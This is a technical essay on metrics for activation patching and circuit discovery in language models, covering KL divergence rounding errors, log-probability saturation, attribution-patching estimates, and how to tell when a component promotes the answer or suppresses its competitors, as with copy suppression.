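Most edges in a model barely affect the output, so their KL scores are tiny. In November 2026, Yang, Tang and colleagues showed in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* that standard code often computes these scores incorrectly. They tested auto-circuit, a PyTorch library for circuit discovery, by patching one edge at a time. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative or differed by more than 10% from a higher-precision calculation on the same logits.

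| Setting | Wrong scores, single precision | Top 1,000 edges recovered, single precision | Top 1,000 edges recovered, half precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 19% | 100% | 96% |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | 46% | 100% | 70% |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 medium | 59% | 100% | 38% |

Single precision stores each number in 32 bits, or about seven significant digits, and is the default. Half precision uses 16 bits.

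The errors come from subtracting nearly equal numbers. Suppose the clean run gives two tokens 50% each, and a patch changes this to 50.01% and 49.99%. The two terms of the KL sum are then about −0.0001 and +0.0001, and they almost cancel, leaving 0.00000002. Both logprobs are close to −0.69, where single precision can round a number by up to 0.00000003. The rounding error in one logprob can therefore be larger than the KL divergence, and the computed result can even be negative. In general, if two distributions differ by a small relative amount δ, the terms are of order δ but their sum is only of order δ².

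Setting negative results to zero, the usual advice, hides the symptom without correcting the positive scores that are also wrong. Yang and colleagues instead rewrite the sum so that no term can be negative:

KL = Σ [P_clean(i) × w_i − P_clean(i) + P(i)], where w_i = log [P_clean(i) / P(i)]

Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the two extra terms cancel over the whole vocabulary without changing the total. The rewritten code also calculates w_i from differences between the two runs' logits, which avoids the rounding in stored logprobs. When w_i is close to zero, the code uses a series. With this version, none of the single-precision scores in the three settings was wrong.

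The errors had little effect on single-precision rankings because they affected only scores below about 0.000001. The rank correlation with the accurate scores was above 0.99 for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, 0.97 for the later-year task and 0.94 for GPT-2 medium. At a threshold of 0.000001, the library's decisions were wrong for 84, 25 and 23 edges respectively, out of roughly 30,000 in each setting. At 0.0001, none were wrong. Conmy and colleagues used thresholds for the indirect-object circuits that were thousands of times higher than the affected range, so these errors are unlikely to explain their results.

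Half precision is a more serious problem, and a better formula solves only part of it. The corrected code recovered at least 99.8% of the top 1,000 edges in all three settings, but those were the top edges of a model running in half precision. Rounding inside the model had already changed the scores. Even when they were calculated accurately, their rank correlation with the single-precision model's scores was only 0.63, 0.63 and 0.39. *PAHQ* (2025) describes a related failure when ACDC runs in 8 bits or fewer, where an edge's effect can round to zero or disappear when the model adds it to larger activations.

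Rounding can also make a KL divergence infinite. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that the softmax often rounded very small probabilities to zero, for example in Pythia-160M. Because KL divergence divides by these probabilities, the paper reports logit and probability differences instead, although its completed KL experiments led to similar conclusions.

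## Why log-probability levels off for confident answers

Log-probability saturates because a probability cannot exceed 1, so its logarithm cannot exceed 0. How quickly it levels off depends on how probable the answer already is.

### The slope is one minus the probability

Log-odds have no ceiling, so they make a convenient scale for measuring how fast logprob flattens. Write LO for Mary's log-odds, log [p / (1 − p)]. Solving for p and taking the logarithm gives

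log p = −log(1 + exp(−LO))

If a component raises Mary's logit and leaves every other logit alone, LO rises by exactly the same amount. The slope of logprob in Mary's logit is therefore the derivative of this expression:

slope = exp(−LO) / (1 + exp(−LO)) = 1 − p

When Mary is very unlikely, the slope is close to 1, and logprob rises by nearly as much as her logit. When she is almost certain, the slope is close to 0. In this table, each row adds 2 to Mary's logit:

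| Log-odds | Probability | Logprob | Slope | Logprob gained from the last 2 logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | −2.127 | 0.881 | |
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.693 | 0.500 | 1.434 |
| 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 | 0.119 | 0.566 |
| 4 | 0.982 | −0.018 | 0.018 | 0.109 |
| 6 | 0.998 | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.016 |

The first step raises the log-probability about 90 times as much as the last, although the model's logits change by the same amount in both. Once Mary is this likely, each further increase of 2 logits closes about 86% of the remaining gap between the log-probability and its maximum of zero, so further increases soon have almost no effect on it.

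Probability's slope with respect to log-odds is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and approaches 0 as p nears 0 or 1. If the log-odds of "Mary" rise from −6 to −4, its logprob rises by 1.98 but its probability by only 0.016. If the log-odds rise from 4 to 6, logprob and probability both rise by 0.016. Logprob therefore avoids the flattening near 0 that kept Zhang and Nanda from detecting negative name movers with probability, but it levels off near 1 just as probability does.

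### Being the top guess is not enough

Logprob levels off as the correct answer's probability approaches 1, because its slope with respect to the answer's logit is 1 minus that probability. The answer's rank doesn't affect the slope. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, an answer can be the top guess at a probability of 0.3, where the slope is still 0.7. Adding 1 to its logit then raises its logprob by 0.58, compared with 0.07 at a probability of 0.9. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore put the plateau too early when they write that logprob stops increasing meaningfully once the correct answer becomes the model's top guess.

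When the slope is below 0.5, the answer's probability is above 0.5, so it must be the top guess. An answer can also be the top guess with a lower probability, and the slope is then higher. Heimersheim and Nanda are more accurate in their summary table, where they describe logprob as tracking confidence linearly except close to p = 1.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the saturation to expect on a task, because the average slope is 1 minus the average probability. GPT-2 small gives the indirect object an average probability of 49% in the clean runs, so the average slope is 0.51. That is a moderate loss of sensitivity, although individual prompts may be much more saturated.

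Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the differences between metrics with a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, using the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". They plot several metrics by layer:

- The rank of the correct answer jumps near layer 15, as its logit overtakes the last competitors.
- Logprob flattens after layer 17.
- Probability jumps around layer 17 and flattens after layer 18.
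- The logit difference keeps moving after the other metrics have flattened.

So even in their own example, logprob flattens about two layers after the answer becomes the top prediction. Probability appears to flatten even later, probably because of how the curves are scaled. When an answer climbs from 0.1% to nearly 100%, it has made 90% of its rise in logprob by the time it reaches 50%, but only half of its rise in probability. Close to 100%, the two metrics change at almost the same rate.

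The logit difference shows that the layers after 17 still contribute to the answer, although logprob alone might suggest that they do nothing. This example illustrates saturation on one prompt in one model, so it doesn't show how common saturation is.

### Equal contributions, unequal credit

Suppose that four components each add 2 to Mary's logit, and together they take her log-odds from −2 in the corrupted run to 6 in the clean run. In log-odds, each is worth 25% of the gap however the researcher patches it. In logprob, the result depends on the experiment:

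| Experiment | Share of the gap in logprob |
|---|---|
| Denoise one component alone | 67% restored |
| Noise one component alone | 0.7% lost |
| Denoise all four, one after another | 67%, 27%, 5% and 0.7% restored |

The effects of these four components add up, but the curve of the logarithm makes the components look redundant. Each looks almost sufficient by itself under denoising, and none looks necessary under noising. Real redundancy produces the same pattern, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit, where either A or B is enough for C.

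Components with backups are even harder to detect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backups make up for about 70% of a lost contribution, and they argue that the remaining 30% is usually still large enough to notice. This is often true in logits. If a head contributes 3 logits and its backups replace 70% of that, the net loss is 0.9 logits. But if the log-odds of "Mary" started at 6, that loss lowers its logprob by only 0.004.

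Saturation does the most harm in noising, which starts from the clean run, where the model is most confident. A patch that removes four logits from a starting point of 6 lowers logprob by just 0.12 and leaves Mary with a probability of 88%. Denoising one component at a time usually starts from a low probability, where the slope is near 1, so logprob works well until a patch restores most of the behaviour.

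Averaging over prompts adds another distortion. Suppose a patch lowers the log-odds from 6 to 2 on a confident prompt and from 0 to −1 on an uncertain one. Logprob falls by 0.12 on the first prompt and 0.62 on the second. The uncertain prompt therefore supplies 83% of the average effect, although the change in log-odds was four times as large on the confident prompt. Dividing by each prompt's own gap before averaging puts the prompts on a common scale, but logprob remains nonlinear in the log-odds.

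*Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the choice of scale can matter. In its experiments, Llama-2 chat models had to complete factual statements without saying a forbidden word. When the forbidden word was the irrelevant "floor", the 7-billion-parameter model completed "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" with "California" 96.3% of the time. Describing the assistant as "from California" in the instructions caused heads that normally suppress a forbidden word to suppress "California" instead, and its probability fell to 17.7%.

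They reversed most of the damage by patching in activations from the run without those two words. Converting their reported probabilities into the other two scales gives each step a different share of the recovery:

| Components patched | Probability of "California" afterwards | Share in logprob | Share in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top suppressor head | 37.3% | 45% | 23% |
| Next two suppressor heads | 59.9% | 28% | 21% |
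| Four MLPs | 94.3% | 27% | 55% |

The top head had the largest effect on logprob, but the four MLPs together had a larger effect on log-odds than all three heads. This is partly because the MLPs were patched last, when "California" was already the most likely answer. The result is from one prompt, but it shows that saturation can change a ranking well before the answer's probability reaches 99%.

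### Gradients inherit the plateau

Attribution patching replaces the real patch with an estimate based on the slope of the metric at the starting run:

estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) · gradient

Logprob depends on the activations only through LO, so by the chain rule

gradient of log p = (1 − p) × gradient of LO

At log-odds of 6, the gradient of logprob is about 400 times smaller than that of log-odds. This factor is the same for every component, so it does not change the ranking of the estimates on a single prompt. In an average over many prompts, however, those the model answers confidently contribute almost nothing. The size of an estimate can also be badly wrong, since the slope at the start is a poor predictor of the curve further along.

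Take a noising patch that moves Mary's log-odds in a straight line from 6 to −2. These are the estimates of its effect on logprob:

| Method | Change in logprob |
|---|---|
| Real patch | −2.12 |
| Gradient at the clean run | −0.02 |
| The same, with a second-order correction | −0.10 |
| Average of the gradients at five points along the way | −1.44 |
| Five smaller steps, each with a second-order correction | −2.07 |

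An estimate based on the gradient at the clean run misses 99% of the effect. Adding a second-order correction for curvature there hardly helps, because the curve is almost straight at that point as well as almost flat. The estimate becomes useful only when it includes points where the model is less certain.

Starting from the corrupted run produces an overestimate instead. The slope at −2 is 0.88, so the estimated gain from 8 logits is 7.05, but the real gain is 2.12. Nanda, whose version of attribution patching starts from the corrupted run, considers such overestimates acceptable. A researcher can check a false positive with a real patch, but may never look again at a component that scored zero.

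KL divergence has a more basic problem. Its derivative with respect to the logit of token i is

P(i) − P_clean(i)

In the unmodified clean run, P and P_clean are the same, so this is exactly zero for every token, however confident the model is. All first-order estimates of noising patches are then zero too. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) explains that this happens because the clean run is the global minimum of KL divergence, and uses task metrics such as the logit difference to avoid the problem.

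Another solution is to average gradients along a path between the corrupted and clean inputs. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) do this by feeding the model blends of the two inputs, usually at five points. KL divergence then has a usable gradient because the blended runs do not match the clean one. They call the method EAP-IG because it extends edge attribution patching with integrated gradients.

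They tested it by building circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small and measuring how much of the model's performance each circuit preserved. The largest improvements were on subject-verb agreement and on naming the category a thing belongs to. For agreement, circuits from ordinary gradients failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges. For categories, the KL version of EAP-IG produced a 2,000-edge circuit that fully matched the model's performance, while the circuit from ordinary gradients got only halfway.

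Hanna and colleagues scored both tasks by probability difference, which flattens as the model becomes certain. That might explain part of the improvement from averaging, but not all of it, because averaging also helped substantially when the model had to name the country for a capital city, which they scored by logit difference. On the indirect-object task, also scored by logit difference, both gradient methods stalled at about 60% of the model's performance, while real patching soon passed 80%.

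A transformer can also saturate before the final softmax. Nanda points out that attention weights near 0 or 1 and many inactive MLP neurons also have almost no gradient. A better output metric cannot remove saturation inside the model.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, give evidence of such a region. For one edge in the indirect-object task, they found gradients close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path between the two activations. Their losses are logit or probability differences, so the logarithm in logprob did not cause these near-zero gradients. They replace the straight path with one that follows the model's gradients, which improved how well the circuits matched the model by up to 17.7%.

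Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors attribution patching makes when the metric is log-probability. They compared its gradient estimates with real patches for the five most important components in each of 14 combinations of model and task. The average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of real effects. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, real patching ranked head 4.11 seventh, but attribution patching ranked it 27th because it underestimated the head's effect by a factor of 4.4.

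Their correction uses curvature, as in the last row of the table of estimates. With five steps, it reduced the error on indirect objects in GPT-2 small from 18% to 3%, but on factual prompts in Pythia-410M the error fell only from 69% to 64%. Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the network downstream of the patched component, which includes every later attention and MLP layer as well as the final softmax. They did not repeat the comparison with an unsaturated metric, so it is unknown how much of the error comes from logprob itself.

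### Metrics that keep rising

The logit difference is the simplest remedy because its slope with respect to the "Mary" logit is always 1, but it requires a wrong answer to compare "Mary" with.

*Forbidden Facts* uses log-odds, which don't require choosing a competing answer. It gives the example of an answer whose probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%. The answer's logprob rises by only 0.01, but if the other logits stay fixed, its logit and log-odds both rise by 9.22. The paper also proves that adding any amount to one logit, with the others fixed, adds exactly that amount to its log-odds.

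The metric suits their task. They kept only facts that the model completed correctly more than half the time when a different word was forbidden, so the slope of logprob was below 0.5 on every prompt before they forbade the answer. Forbidding the answer reduced its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, or about 7 in log-odds.

Log-odds contain the logarithm of a sum, so the effects of separate contributions may not add up to their joint effect. *Forbidden Facts* tests this by replacing the contributions of individual heads and MLPs to the final residual stream, without recomputing later layers. The sum of the separate effects was close to the effect of replacing the components together when only a few were replaced, but the joint effect was greater than the sum when more were replaced.

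In single precision, a probability within about 0.00000006 of 1 rounds to exactly 1, so computing the log-odds as log [p / (1 − p)] divides by zero once they reach about 17. Computing the log-odds directly from the logits avoids this.

Log-odds have some of logprob's other weaknesses. A boost shared by both names does not cancel, and a rise in log-odds does not show whether the answer's logit went up or its competitors' logits went down.

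Another option is to subtract the average logit of the whole vocabulary from the answer's logit, as *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) does before comparing runs. This score does not saturate, and a boost shared by all tokens does not affect it. But with 50,000 tokens in the average, a patch that raises the logit of the competing answer, John, by 5 would lower the score by only 0.0001. The score therefore tracks the answer's own logit well but shows very little about whether the model prefers that answer to its competitors.

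### When a plateau is the right result

Log-odds increase by 9.22 when a probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%, and by 9.19 when it rises from 1% to 99%. This is strange if the question is what the model will write, because the first rise prevents about one error in a hundred samples, while the second turns a model that almost always fails into one that almost always succeeds.

The two changes score 0.01 and 4.59 in logprob, which is much closer to their practical importance. Logprob also matches the training objective, under which the loss falls very little when a model becomes more confident in an answer it already gives 99% of the time. From this point of view, the plateau accurately reflects behaviour that has stopped changing.

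For some behavioural questions, a 99% probability of the answer is not good enough. Over a million samples, raising it to 99.9999% reduces the expected number of errors from 10,000 to about one. Someone studying rare failures would want a metric that reflects this difference, such as log-odds or the logarithm of the error rate. But if the model always outputs its top token, its output stops changing once the answer ranks first, so even logprob is more sensitive than the behaviour.

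Questions about mechanism are different, because a model's internal signals can keep growing after its answers have stopped changing. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied how models choose a letter in multiple-choice questions and found that the logit differences between the letters kept growing during training. They measure the effects of patching in both logits and probabilities. Logits measure what each component adds, while probabilities show how the answer letters compare with the rest of the vocabulary and allow comparisons between models with different logit scales.

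*Test, then Route* and *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* both add a direct measure of behaviour to a graded score. The first counts flipped answers, and the second measures how often a patch changes the model's first token.

The right metric depends on what a researcher would conclude from a score near zero. With logprob, such a score can support the claim that removing a component barely changes the model's answers on prompts like these, but the component may still play a part in producing those answers.

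To test that second claim, the researcher can measure the logit difference or log-odds. They can also repeat the patch where the model is less certain, either on harder prompts or after noising other components. In the example with four equal components, noising one in the clean run lowers Mary's logprob by 0.016, but noising the same one after the other three lowers it by 1.43.

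## Raising the answer or suppressing its competitors

Even far below its ceiling, a rise in logprob does not reveal its cause. With N again standing for the normaliser, log Σ exp(z_i), a patch changes Mary's logprob by

change in log p(Mary) = change in z_Mary − change in N

The score therefore rises when Mary's logit rises or when the competing logits fall and lower N. Heimersheim and Nanda call this problem inhibition.

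### Different patches, same score

Suppose that a corrupted run gives Mary a logit of 2, John a logit of 4, and three other tokens a logit of 0 each. Mary's logprob is then −2.174. Three different patches bring it to −0.878:

| | Before | Raise Mary by 1.713 | Lower John by 2 | Lower all four competitors by 1.713 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of Mary | 2 | 3.713 | 2 | 2 |
| Logit of John | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.287 |
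| Logit of each other token | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.713 |
| Log-probability of Mary | −2.174 | −0.878 | −0.878 | −0.878 |
| Logit difference | −2 | −0.287 | 0 | −0.287 |
| Probability of John | 84.0% | 55.4% | 41.6% | 55.4% |
| Probability of the other three together | 4.6% | 3.0% | 16.9% | 3.0% |

Probability and log-odds cannot separate these patches either, since both depend only on Mary's probability. The logit difference rises by 1.71 when Mary's logit goes up and by 2.00 when John's goes down, but the cause cannot be identified from either number. A rise of 2.00 could also come from raising Mary's logit by 2, or from raising it by 1 and lowering John's by 1.

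The probabilities of the other tokens distinguish raising Mary's logit from lowering John's. Raising Mary's logit cuts the probability of every other token by about a third, so the three bystanders drop from 4.6% to 3.0%. Lowering John's logit multiplies the probability of every other token, including Mary, by 3.7, so the bystanders climb from 4.6% to 16.9%.

### A constant added to every logit

Lowering all four competitors by 1.713 produces the same probabilities as raising Mary by 1.713. The two sets of logits differ by the same constant for every token, which does not affect the softmax output. "The patch raised Mary" and "the patch lowered everything else equally" therefore describe the same change in the output. A researcher can usefully ask whether a patch lowered particular competitors relative to the rest of the vocabulary.

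The raw logits differ between the two cases, but only by convention. Adding the same vector v to every token's stored vector adds v · x to every logit, which leaves every probability unchanged on all prompts. Yet a head that seemed to raise Mary's logit in the original model might seem to lower the other tokens' logits in the altered one.

Mean-centring fixes the zero point of the logits by subtracting the vocabulary's average logit from each one. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest it for scoring patches by a single logit, and TransformerLens does it by default. In the example, centring gives 2.17 for Mary, 2.46 for John and −1.54 for each of the other tokens, whether the patch raised Mary's logit or lowered all the others. A component that adds the same amount to every logit now scores zero.

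Centring cannot show which of the two equivalent descriptions is the true one, because there is no such fact in the output. It simply measures every token against the average token. It also leaves two practical problems:

- A boost to a small group of tokens survives almost intact. If a head adds 2 to 1,000 names in a vocabulary of 50,000, the average rises by only 0.04, so Mary's centred logit still rises by 1.96.
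- Changes elsewhere can leak into Mary's score. Lowering John by 2 in the five-token example lowers the average by 0.4, so Mary's centred logit rises by 0.4 although the patch never touched her. With 50,000 tokens the leak from one competitor is negligible, but a patch that lowered 10,000 of them by 2 would again add 0.4.

### Copy suppression, step by step

The ambiguity would matter little if models only ever raised the tokens they favour. *Copy Suppression* gives the most detailed evidence that they also lower particular tokens. Its subject is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers. On the prompt "All's fair in love and", it works like this:

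1. Earlier layers predict "love" as the next word, because it has already appeared.
2. At the final token, head 10.7 picks up this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes a vector into the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love".

The right continuation, "war", becomes more likely even if the head doesn't change that token's logit. Someone scoring the head by the logprob of "war" would see that the head helps, and might wrongly conclude that it recalls the proverb.

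*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al.) checked the last two steps in the head's weights. It computed what the head would write if it attended only to a given token, for each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten that the head lowered most. It also computed which token the head would attend to most if the model were predicting a given token. In 95.7% of cases, it was that same token. GPT-2 small uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to score them, so the head might simply have been matching similar vectors. But replacing the prediction with an ordinary token input made the match much weaker.

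They then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and ran the model on ordinary web text. What remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the output when measured by KL divergence, but only 45% when measured by the average absolute change in loss. Copy suppression is clearly the head's main function, but how much of the head's effect it explains depends on the metric.

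On the indirect-object task, the model is about to copy "Mary", which is the right answer, so the same mechanism makes the head a negative component. Logit difference picked out this negative role more reliably than probability did. On "All's fair in love and", the head helps because the token the model is about to copy is wrong.

### Lists and negation in larger models

A model listing three Chinese cities must avoid naming Beijing twice, so lists are a natural place to look for suppression. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied lists of cities, songs and films in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They kept only the prompts on which a model got all three answers right, between 116 and 1,285 for each combination of model and topic. They multiplied the output of each attention layer and MLP by the stored token vectors to see which answers it raised or lowered.

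The MLPs raised the logits of all three answers at every step, including those already given. But from about layer 28, both attention and the MLPs lowered the logits of the earlier answers. To find the source, Yan and Jia isolated the part of the attention output that came from the earlier answers' own tokens, and found that it lowered those answers. They also blocked attention from the final token to the earlier answers and compared the MLP outputs. Access to those tokens made the MLPs lower the earlier answers further and raise the new ones, so a single source token can drive both suppression and promotion.

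Yan and Jia treat a positive logit as promotion and a negative one as suppression, but the sign depends on an arbitrary baseline. The contrast between answers the model has already given and new ones is better evidence, because a constant added to every token's logit cannot push some answers down and others up. They analyze only successful lists, so their results don't show whether weak suppression makes a model repeat itself.

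Suppression is one possible explanation of how language models handle negation. To complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model could promote animals in general and suppress amphibians, or it could construct a representation of "not an amphibian" and promote whatever fits. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues looked for both mechanisms in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using 162 questions in four templates each (*How Language Models Process Negation*, 2026).

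Restricting attention in a few layers at a time showed that the layers around layer 14 of Llama were important for handling "not". Zhou and colleagues took the ten tokens that each attention layer from 10 to 18 raised most and the ten it lowered most, and had another language model judge whether these tokens related to the negated concept. They found raised tokens that fitted the negation, such as "solid" for "not gas", in over 80% of examples, and lowered tokens related to the negated concept, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe", in over 30%. In Llama, both kinds of evidence peaked at layer 14.

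They conclude that the models do both and that construction plays the larger part. Ranking the tokens avoids the baseline problem, but the two percentages don't measure strength, because one matching token was enough to count an example. "Not gas" also has more related words to match than "gas" does. Later MLPs provide some further support. Zhou and colleagues broke these MLPs' outputs into sparse features and found interpretable ones that raised fitting tokens in 8 of about 20 examples. The tokens those features lowered mostly made no sense.

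*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) also provides causal evidence from the indirect-object task. Early in training, Pythia models go through a stage in which they prefer the repeated name, John. In the finished 160-million-parameter model, one head directly lowers John's logit. At the early stage, that head gave the repeated mention less than 1% of its attention and barely affected John's logit. Transplanting the corresponding head's finished weights into early versions of three Pythia models alone produced 35% to 68% of the improvement in logit difference from full training.

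### When a head stops promoting a competitor

A competitor's logit can also fall because the components that raise it contribute less. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of "John" this way, by steering the name movers away from it. Head 10.7, by contrast, lowers a token's logit directly by writing against it.

The two mechanisms can have the same effect on every output metric, but holding the name movers' attention fixed should distinguish them. Patching an S-inhibition head should then barely affect John's logit, whereas a head that writes against John would still lower it. Yan and Jia considered both mechanisms for lists, where a model could redirect attention so that it never promotes answers it has already given, or promote every answer and then lower those ones. They found that MLPs keep raising the old answers, which favours the second account.

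Some work uses "suppression" to mean that a component which normally promotes an answer promotes it less. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37% to 71% of the cases where a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one. When Gemma 3 12B answered the negated question correctly, several middle-layer heads, including 31.13, paid less attention to "Spain" and so gave less support to "Madrid". Restoring what these heads had read from "Spain" strengthened the preference for "Madrid" again. Certain MLP neurons also promoted a favoured alternative such as "Paris".

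Yoon and colleagues call the first change suppressing the original answer, though the heads are promoting that answer less rather than writing against it. Their main score, the gap between the logprobs of the two answers, would move in the same direction whether components supported "Madrid" less, wrote directly against it or supported "Paris" more. They could distinguish these cases only by examining attention and the outputs of individual components.

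### Suppressors that depend on earlier heads

A copy-suppressing head acts on what earlier heads have predicted, so patching an earlier head also changes how much suppression follows. Suppose a denoised name mover adds 3 to Mary's logit, and head 10.7 then subtracts 1 because the model now predicts Mary more strongly, so the measured total effect is 2. If noising the same name mover removes 3 and the reduced suppression adds 1 back, the logit falls by 2. In both cases, the measured effect understates what the name mover writes.

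*Copy Suppression* estimates the size of this effect when the name movers are missing by measuring how much each later head's contribution to Mary's lead increases. The two negative heads supplied 39% of the combined increase. They had been lowering the prediction of Mary, which was weaker without the name movers, so they lowered it less.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* measures the same dependence in finer steps. Instead of simply removing name movers 9.6 and 9.9, its experiments vary their signal along a scale, λ. At λ = 1 the heads keep their clean activations, and at λ = −1 they have those from a prompt with the two names exchanged. At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later head, r, contributed to the correct name's lead, and fitted

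contribution of r = own_r + γ_r × λ

own_r is the part of the head's contribution that does not depend on the name movers. If γ_r is negative, the head's contribution falls as theirs rises, and the paper calls the head a counterweight. Of the ten later heads in the published circuit, seven followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886. Moving the name movers from clean to exchanged activations therefore raised its contribution by about 1.8 logits, which offset part of the damage.

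The paper argues that the opposition is already present in the clean run and shrinks in proportion to the name movers' signal, so nothing switches on to repair the model after an ablation. The measurements support a smooth response more firmly than an exactly linear one, because other smooth curves can fit the same points.

A head can have a negative slope without suppressing anything. Five of the seven counterweights are backup name movers, and *Copy Suppression* found that backups raise the names they attend to, but attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it. When the name movers are active, head 10.7 lowers Mary more and a backup raises Mary less. Both effects produce a negative slope, so the slope has the same ambiguity as logprob.

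Suppressors can also affect each other. Head 11.10's response did not fit a line at first, because it depended on the name movers largely through 10.7. When the researchers controlled 10.7 along with the name movers, 11.10 followed a line and its slope changed from −0.07 to −0.27. Patching a name mover therefore changes 10.7 and then 11.10, and the final score combines all of these effects.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching for such cases. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish a component that passes on an earlier head's signal from one that adjusts a signal that also reaches the output directly. Path patching changes only what one component receives from the earlier head. In the example, sending the name mover's new output straight to the logits, with later heads held fixed, would recover the 3.

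### Whether suppression should count

Heimersheim and Nanda accept that a researcher may want a score that includes suppression, but they worry that raising an answer and suppressing its competitors probably involve different mechanisms, which may be better tracked separately.

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, chose a metric precisely because it includes suppression. They gave Llama 3.2 1B Instruct multiple-choice questions and told it to answer as, for example, a "good student" or an "Asian student". They then took questions that it answered correctly under one persona and incorrectly under another, and patched activations from the successful run into the failed one. Their score was

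relative logit difference = change in z_correct − change in the mean of z_A, z_B, z_C and z_D

Their reason was that some components may support the right letter by lowering the wrong ones, and the change in the correct logit alone would miss them. If a patch lowers all three wrong letters by 1 and leaves the right one alone, the mean falls by 0.75 and the score is 0.75. Raising the right letter by 1 gives 1 − 0.25, which is also 0.75. In general, the formula simplifies to

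relative logit difference = ¾ × (change in z_correct − average change in the three wrong logits)

The score is therefore three quarters of the difference between the right answer's logit and the average wrong answer's logit. It counts suppression of the wrong answers, as Poonia and Jain intended, but does not distinguish it from a boost to the right one. They found eight attention heads with a large positive effect and four with a large negative one, but the score does not show which of the eight raised the right letter's logit and which lowered those of the wrong letters.

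Their decision to use a relative score makes sense for predicting which letter the model will choose, since ruling out three options identifies the fourth. If the four letters hold nearly all the probability, raising the correct logit produces nearly the same output as lowering the other three by the same amount. The case for separating these two effects is stronger when the aim is to explain what a head does. Recording the correct logit and the average wrong logit separately takes no extra computation, and the relative score is just the difference between them.

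### Telling promotion from suppression

The most direct check is to compare centred logits before and after the patch for Mary, John and several tokens that should be unaffected. A third name, such as Alice, shows whether the patch raised the logits of names in general, and a word such as "the" shows whether it affected the vocabulary more widely. A plot of only the logit difference doesn't show whether Mary rose or John fell, or whether other tokens changed too.

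*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports the logprobs of the clean and corrupted answers separately, next to the logit difference. Separate logprobs can still mislead because both contain the normaliser. In the five-token example, John's logprob falls by 0.70 when the patch lowers John's logit, but it also falls by 0.42 when the patch only raises Mary's. A bystander's logprob is more informative because it moves in opposite directions in the two cases, falling by 0.42 when Mary's logit rises and rising by 1.30 when John's falls.

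If the patch leaves a token's logit unchanged, the token's logprob changes by as much as the normaliser, in the opposite direction. The researcher can also compute the normaliser directly, preferably from centred logits, which give the same result whether the patch is described as raising Mary or, equivalently, as lowering all her competitors equally. In the example, the centred normaliser rises by 0.07 under either description, but falls by 0.90 if the patch lowers only John. If the centred normaliser falls a lot while Mary's centred logit changes little, most of her gain in logprob came from weaker competitors.

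Dahiya and Blondin's score, the three-name margin, is Mary's logit minus the larger of John's logit and the logit of a name absent from the prompt. When they replaced the outputs of heads that copied the wrong name early in training, the ordinary logit difference clearly improved in all four models. The three-name margin also rose in all four, but the 95% interval for the increase excluded zero in only two.

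The margin is meant to require an improvement over both other names, but it does not always do so. While John's logit is well above Alice's, the margin compares Mary only with John. If Alice is one of the three tokens with a logit of 0 in the example, lowering John's logit by 2 raises the margin from −2 to 0, although Mary's lead over Alice remains 2. Reporting that lead separately shows whether Mary has also gained on Alice.

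To find which component is responsible, a researcher can use direct attribution, which applies the final rescaling to a component's output and then multiplies it by each token's unembedding vector. The result should stay in logits because, as Wiegreffe and colleagues point out, a token that a component has pushed down looks the same as an average one after a softmax, with both probabilities near zero.

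A component can contribute negatively to John without targeting John. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares tokens that lost the final prediction with tokens that were never serious candidates. The balance of negative to positive contributions was almost the same for both kinds of token, and removing the eight most negative components raised both by similar amounts. Thousands of components push every token down in every context, so a component's contribution to John should be compared with its contributions to other names and to random words.

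*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) makes such a comparison in a model that places digits in a grid. One head lowers a digit's logit throughout any column that already contains the digit, and raises it in columns that still lack the digit. Replacing the head's output with its average revealed a suppression gap of 1.43 logits in the columns the head handles, against −0.17 in the control. The contrast links the suppression to a rule of the puzzle, and the ablation shows that the suppression affects the model's output.

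Direct attribution would still miss an S-inhibition head, because the head affects John's logit through the name movers. The researcher can patch the head and compare all later components' direct contributions to that logit before and after. If the logit fell because the name movers stopped copying "John", their positive contributions will be smaller, and no component will have a new negative contribution.

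## When damage to the wrong answer looks like recovery

A patch can also lower John's logit without targeting John. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the logit difference can produce a false positive when a patch simply damages the model. The corrupted run favours John, so his logit can fall the furthest. If a patch pushes the whole output towards uniform, his logit falls more than Mary's, and the logit difference improves although the model has become no better at choosing her.

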